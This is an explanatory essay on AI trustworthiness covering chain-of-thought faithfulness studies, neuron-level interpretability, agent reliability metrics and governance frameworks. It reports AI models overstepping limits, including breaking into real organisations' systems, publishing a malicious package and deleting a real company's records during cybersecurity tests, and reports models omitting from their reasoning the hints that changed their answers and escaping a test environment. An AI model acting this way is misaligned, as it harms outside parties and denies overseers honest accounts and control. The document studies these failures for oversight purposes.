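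Young tested 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always favoured a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models were not clearly better. Young also tried a second method, which counted any reasoning containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and had three other models vote on the rest.

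| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by key phrases first |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A label in the question's data lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
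| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the first column that models disclose social pressure less readily than rule-breaking. The second column doesn't support this, because the professor's opinion ranks highest there. The two methods partly measure different things. If a model mentions the professor and then makes up a scientific argument for the same option, a search for key phrases would count that as disclosure, even though the model hasn't given the reason it switched.

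The percentages also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's main measure, nearly twice the figure in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge was more generous. So no single number describes how faithful a model is, but in both studies the reasoning omitted what had changed the answer in a substantial share of cases.

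A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but the models may have left the hint out simply because they were asked to pick an option.

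The design has other limits. A model can copy a suggested letter without reasoning, but it may need to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult problem. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that changed its answer for an unrelated reason could be counted as unfaithful. Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoided them and looked for contradictions in answers to standard questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

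Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the text short or inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the text. The effect of these edits varied considerably between tasks, so a model whose reasoning is a good guide in mathematics may need separate testing on loan applications. The 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also give reasons not to rely on written reasoning alone as a guide to behaviour.

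### Reading a model's neurons

If a model's text leaves things out, researchers can look for them inside the model. Its layers contain neurons, small units that each compute one number. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have more concepts than neurons, an idea called superposition. They therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. The second network may misrepresent the first, which is the same problem Rudin raised.

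Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are readable as they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

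Cammarata attributes much of the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks many neurons that appear to mix several jobs have a single job that expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", though a stricter judge might count that as two jobs. Cammarata accepts that the 90 per cent figure depends on such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

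Other studies support parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that tracing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of the neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. This is a better test than asking whether the description sounds right, because a false description would fail it. The test is still fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and even a rough description of a neuron for Colorado is enough to tell the passages it responds to from random ones.

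In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, John the Ripper (a password-cracking tool) and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. This measure is narrower than Cammarata's because it can miss a neuron that contributes two unrelated concepts on different occasions.

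The most direct criticism comes from a little-known group, inneratom-ai (2026). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The group has not yet tested the 90 per cent claim, which could be true despite these results. If it is, then in Lipton's terms a person could understand every part of the model and still be unable to work through the whole. Someone who read one neuron's label per second would need more than three days to get through a single token of the largest model. In practice, other AI systems would have to summarise the neurons, and those summaries would be further explanations that need testing.

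If the findings hold up, auditors could use them to check what a model writes. If a refusal cites an applicant's debts, an auditor could look for active neurons related to her sex, switch them off, and see whether the decision changes. Early results are encouraging but limited. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The method also requires the model's weights, so a bank that rents a closed model would have to rely on the developer.

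### Documents, explanations and understanding

A system can have transparency, explainability or interpretability without having the other two. The research institute AI2 publishes the data, code and weights of its OLMo models, which is about as transparent as a developer can be. In Young's main measure, the smaller OLMo model still failed to acknowledge the hint in 43 per cent of the cases where it mattered, and publishing seven billion weights doesn't make them understandable. COMPAS may be interpretable but not transparent, since its maker's staff can probably follow the formula but defendants can't see it.

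These gaps matter to anyone who checks fairness by reading explanations. An auditor might read a language model's reasons for 1,000 loan decisions and find no mention of sex. That would be weak evidence of fairness, because a model can leave out a factor that influenced its decision and give a plausible reason instead. The auditor should also submit the same applications with only the applicant's sex changed. If 30 decisions changed, and repeating the original applications changed almost none, the model would be treating men and women differently, even though its reasons never mentioned sex. This test won't catch a model that disadvantages women by marking down part-time workers, if most of those workers are women. To detect that, the auditor has to compare results across groups. Explanations are more useful for suggesting what to test, as the asthma finding did.

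Lipton asked in 2016 how anyone could prove that an explanation required by European law was correct "and not merely appeasing". Lipton argued that a worthwhile explanation should make claims that could turn out to be false, and that the person should be able to challenge the decision if they are. A bank's explanation that "your debts were too high" can be tested only if the bank is willing to rerun the model with lower debts.

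For safety, a mention of bad behaviour in a model's reasoning is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut on five occasions. If its reasoning mentions the shortcut 70 per cent of the time, independently each time, a reviewer who reads all five texts will miss the problem about once in 400 times. At 2 per cent, the reviewer will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The lower rate is close to what the Anthropic study found after training had rewarded models for using the hints, so reviewers are most likely to be misled when training encouraged the bad behaviour.

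## Reliability and safety when AI systems act

An AI agent can search the web, change a database or make a payment. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot handle loans from start to finish, which means collecting documents, checking employers, updating records and paying out the money. A customer who read a wrong account number from the old chatbot might have noticed the error, but an agent that makes the same mistake sends $20,000 to a stranger.

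### How errors add up over a long task

If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, and one wrong step ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets nearly every step right would therefore fail 63 per cent of its tasks. To complete 90 per cent of them, it would have to get about 99.9 per cent of its steps right.

The formula treats steps as independent, but one mistake often causes others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders too much or too little stock. Such errors come in clusters. Suppose the bank's agent carries out 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 1,000 steps wrong in total. If the errors are independent, they spoil about 630 tasks. If they come in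 groups of 20, with each group in the same task, they spoil only 50, though each of those failures may be much more serious.

Agents can also find and repair their own mistakes. An agent that caught half of its errors in time to repair them would complete 61 per cent of the 100-step tasks. But it can't reverse a payment once the recipient has spent the money, and a 99 per cent success rate per step, measured on short tasks, might not hold at step 80 of a long one. The bank therefore can't work out a real agent's success rate from the accuracy of single steps, as the 37 per cent figure does, and has to test whole tasks.

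### Right on average and right every time

Average accuracy can hide inconsistency even on single questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five scored 100 per cent when one success in four was enough, so they could solve every family, but not every time.

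Much of this drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that each have a 97 per cent chance of being right are all right only 89 per cent of the time. The consistency score is mostly the same error rate, expressed in a form useful to someone who needs every answer to be right.

Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. The questions also test answers, not actions. The results still matter to a bank whose agent reads scanned payslips, because visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

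### Measuring an agent's reliability

Two AI agents that process loan applications for a bank can each complete 90 per cent of their tasks but need very different amounts of checking. If one fails on joint applications and no others, the bank can send those to a loan officer, but if the other fails at random, the bank has to check every application.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four parts, which it measures in twelve ways.

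| Part | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing each time | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the actions and the cost |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Reworded the request, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Asked for its confidence after each task |
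| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious that is | Had a language model review the record of the task |

Safety here is part of reliability, although most official lists separate the two. It covers only the damage an agent does while carrying out a legitimate task.

The score for consistency of results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its results are consistent.

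Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks that required web browsing and work with files, and on 26 that simulated customer service for an airline. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the others. Most models handled tool failures well, but rewording a request changed the results of many. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

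The overall reliability score includes the Brier score, which Ren and colleagues found to rise with accuracy. This gave more accurate models a built-in advantage, which makes the small gains more striking. But the study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of connecting each model to its tools, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the leading ones. Other researchers also found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. On the full set, an agent that confidently solved a task could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

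The safety score is:

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the overall average, because good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. The score itself can also hide one, since an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks gets 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a serious violation in 1 per cent. The bank could tolerate the first agent if the violations were untidy records, but not the second if it paid strangers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says it is common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. It also calls for tests of recoverability and governability in systems that act, roughly whether people can undo what an agent did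 and keep it under control. The bank should therefore report the number of serious violations its agent commits separately, along with how many of them it reversed.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It analysed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

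An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It also wasn't told which systems were part of the exercise. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, with no human turns.

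There were four incidents, covering seven runs:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised the mistake.
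- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The last incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later search of 481 million found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic first described the events as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when that could cause harm. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the incidents,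 which is important because Anthropic is judging its own products.

### The set-up, the model's judgement and the limits on access

The test set-up can't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, and checking a connection takes almost no effort. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

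Anthropic examined the models' judgement by restarting runs from points in the original transcripts and editing the evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions, although the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but that pursuing the task distorted its interpretation.

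Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented that incident, but probably not the one with Mythos 5. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

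Third, the limits on what a model can do once it is connected can fail. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour when the company tested them on it. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

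Under the six dimensions, the outcome was a safety failure. The open connection was a fault in the reliability of the test environment, and the models lacked robustness in NIST's 2023 sense, which requires a system to minimise harm in unexpected settings. I put the most weight on the models' judgement, because engineers can close one connection quickly, but a model's recklessness carries over to every environment where someone uses it.

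Newer models are safer in this respect, but still not safe. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may overstate how often they would do so on a real network. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it was not.

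### What the official lists would have flagged

A team using NIST's lists could have found both the model's faults and the partner's. The 2023 framework covers harm in unexpected settings, and the 2024 profile for generative AI includes poorly vetted components from outside suppliers. Neither document lists testing the connection, so the team would have had to think of that test itself.

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act would not have applied, because a hacking test is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. (The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.) Article 14 would still have been useful as a checklist item, because it requires that people can oversee a system and stop it, and nobody stepped in during runs that lasted more than a day. Article 12 covers logs, such as the records that later let Anthropic reconstruct the events, but these were of limited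 use while nobody examined them for seven months.

China's version 3.0 comes closest, because it explicitly mentions models that break out of tests and enter real systems to get a better score. But TC260 published it in September 2026, after the first disclosures, and version 1.0 did not list this among its inherent risks. This supports updating lists quickly, but it doesn't show that the list would have predicted the incidents.

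### Frameworks written for agents

IMDA says that how much an agent can do depends on its action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy, the freedom to choose its own steps. An agent that can only read the bank's records can't delete them however badly it reasons. The framework therefore recommends fixed technical limits over instructions wherever possible. The cybersecurity tests instead relied on instructions that ruled out the internet, and nothing in the environment enforced them. IMDA also warns that realistic tests are themselves risky if they give an agent early access to tools that affect the real world.

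One of the framework's case studies describes Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, such as changes to security settings. The bank could similarly let its agent request missing documents, require approval for changes to customer records, and leave payouts to staff.

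Human approval is a weak safeguard if people give it automatically. A loan officer who approves 500 changes a day, spending four seconds on each, is probably not reading them. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which starts from what an agent can do, such as run code, make payments or send official messages. This works better for agents than starting from a list of their tools, because many tools allow the same action and one tool may allow several actions. Each risk combines a source, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. For example, an agent that can manage files might malfunction and delete a database.

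The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood and sets aside those below its thresholds. In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web has 38 possible risks. Ten remain after scoring, and these require 17 safeguards. An agent that writes and runs software has 48 possible risks, of which 25 remain.

This makes a long list manageable, but the thresholds can remove the wrong risks. The company in the first example keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it would drop a catastrophic but very rare event with scores of 5 and 1. Such failures matter most if an agent's worst mistakes are far worse than its typical ones. The method also depends on knowing what the agent can do. Anthropic's testers believed that the models had no internet access, so a form listing the models' capabilities would have omitted internet access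 and every risk that follows from it. Khoo and colleagues want a central team to check such forms. For the bank, that check should include trying to make the agent do things that, according to the form, it can't do.

### Whether fairness and explainability lose attention

Some recent surveys narrow the list. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on safety and robustness and on privacy and system security, and treats fairness, transparency and accountability as "relevant context". *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) covers power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. Its five dimensions include transparency and interpretability but not fairness.

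| Source | Fairness | Explainability and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Biased actions are one of five types of risk | Users should know what an agent can do and whom to contact |
| Khoo and colleagues | Biased decisions come under discriminatory content, a safety hazard | Monitoring and traceability are part of the system's design |
| Qi and colleagues | Context | Context |
| Al-Refai and colleagues | No dimension | One of five dimensions |
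| Rabanser and colleagues | No measure | No measure |

Attention to fairness has declined more than attention to explainability. Narrowing the list is sensible because a survey can't treat everything in depth, an agent can do irreversible damage in seconds, and fairness is irrelevant to an agent that schedules jobs on a supercomputer. These reasons are weaker for power systems, where an agent might decide who loses electricity in a shortage.

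When an AI agent makes decisions about people, unfairness can compound over steps just as errors do. Suppose a loan application has to pass five steps, and at each one the bank's agent lets through 95 per cent of creditworthy employed applicants and 90 per cent of creditworthy self-employed applicants. After five steps, 77 per cent of the employed applicants remain and 59 per cent of the self-employed. A reviewer might dismiss a gap of 5 points at one step, but over five steps it grows to 18. The agent may also treat applicants unfairly in ways that no final decision records, such as by reminding some more often than others about a missing document. The bank would have to compare the groups at every step to find this unfairness.

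The emphasis in explainability is moving from an agent's own account of its reasons to a record of its actions, which is mostly an improvement. IMDA warns that written reasoning may not be a faithful explanation, and the cybersecurity incidents include a clear example. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A log of connections to outside systems would have been less likely to mislead the monitor.

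A log records only what an agent did. Anthropic needed the reruns, the follow-up questions and an examination of the models' internal activity to conclude that the models had misjudged the evidence. With only the log and the July account, it could have closed the connection without changing the models.
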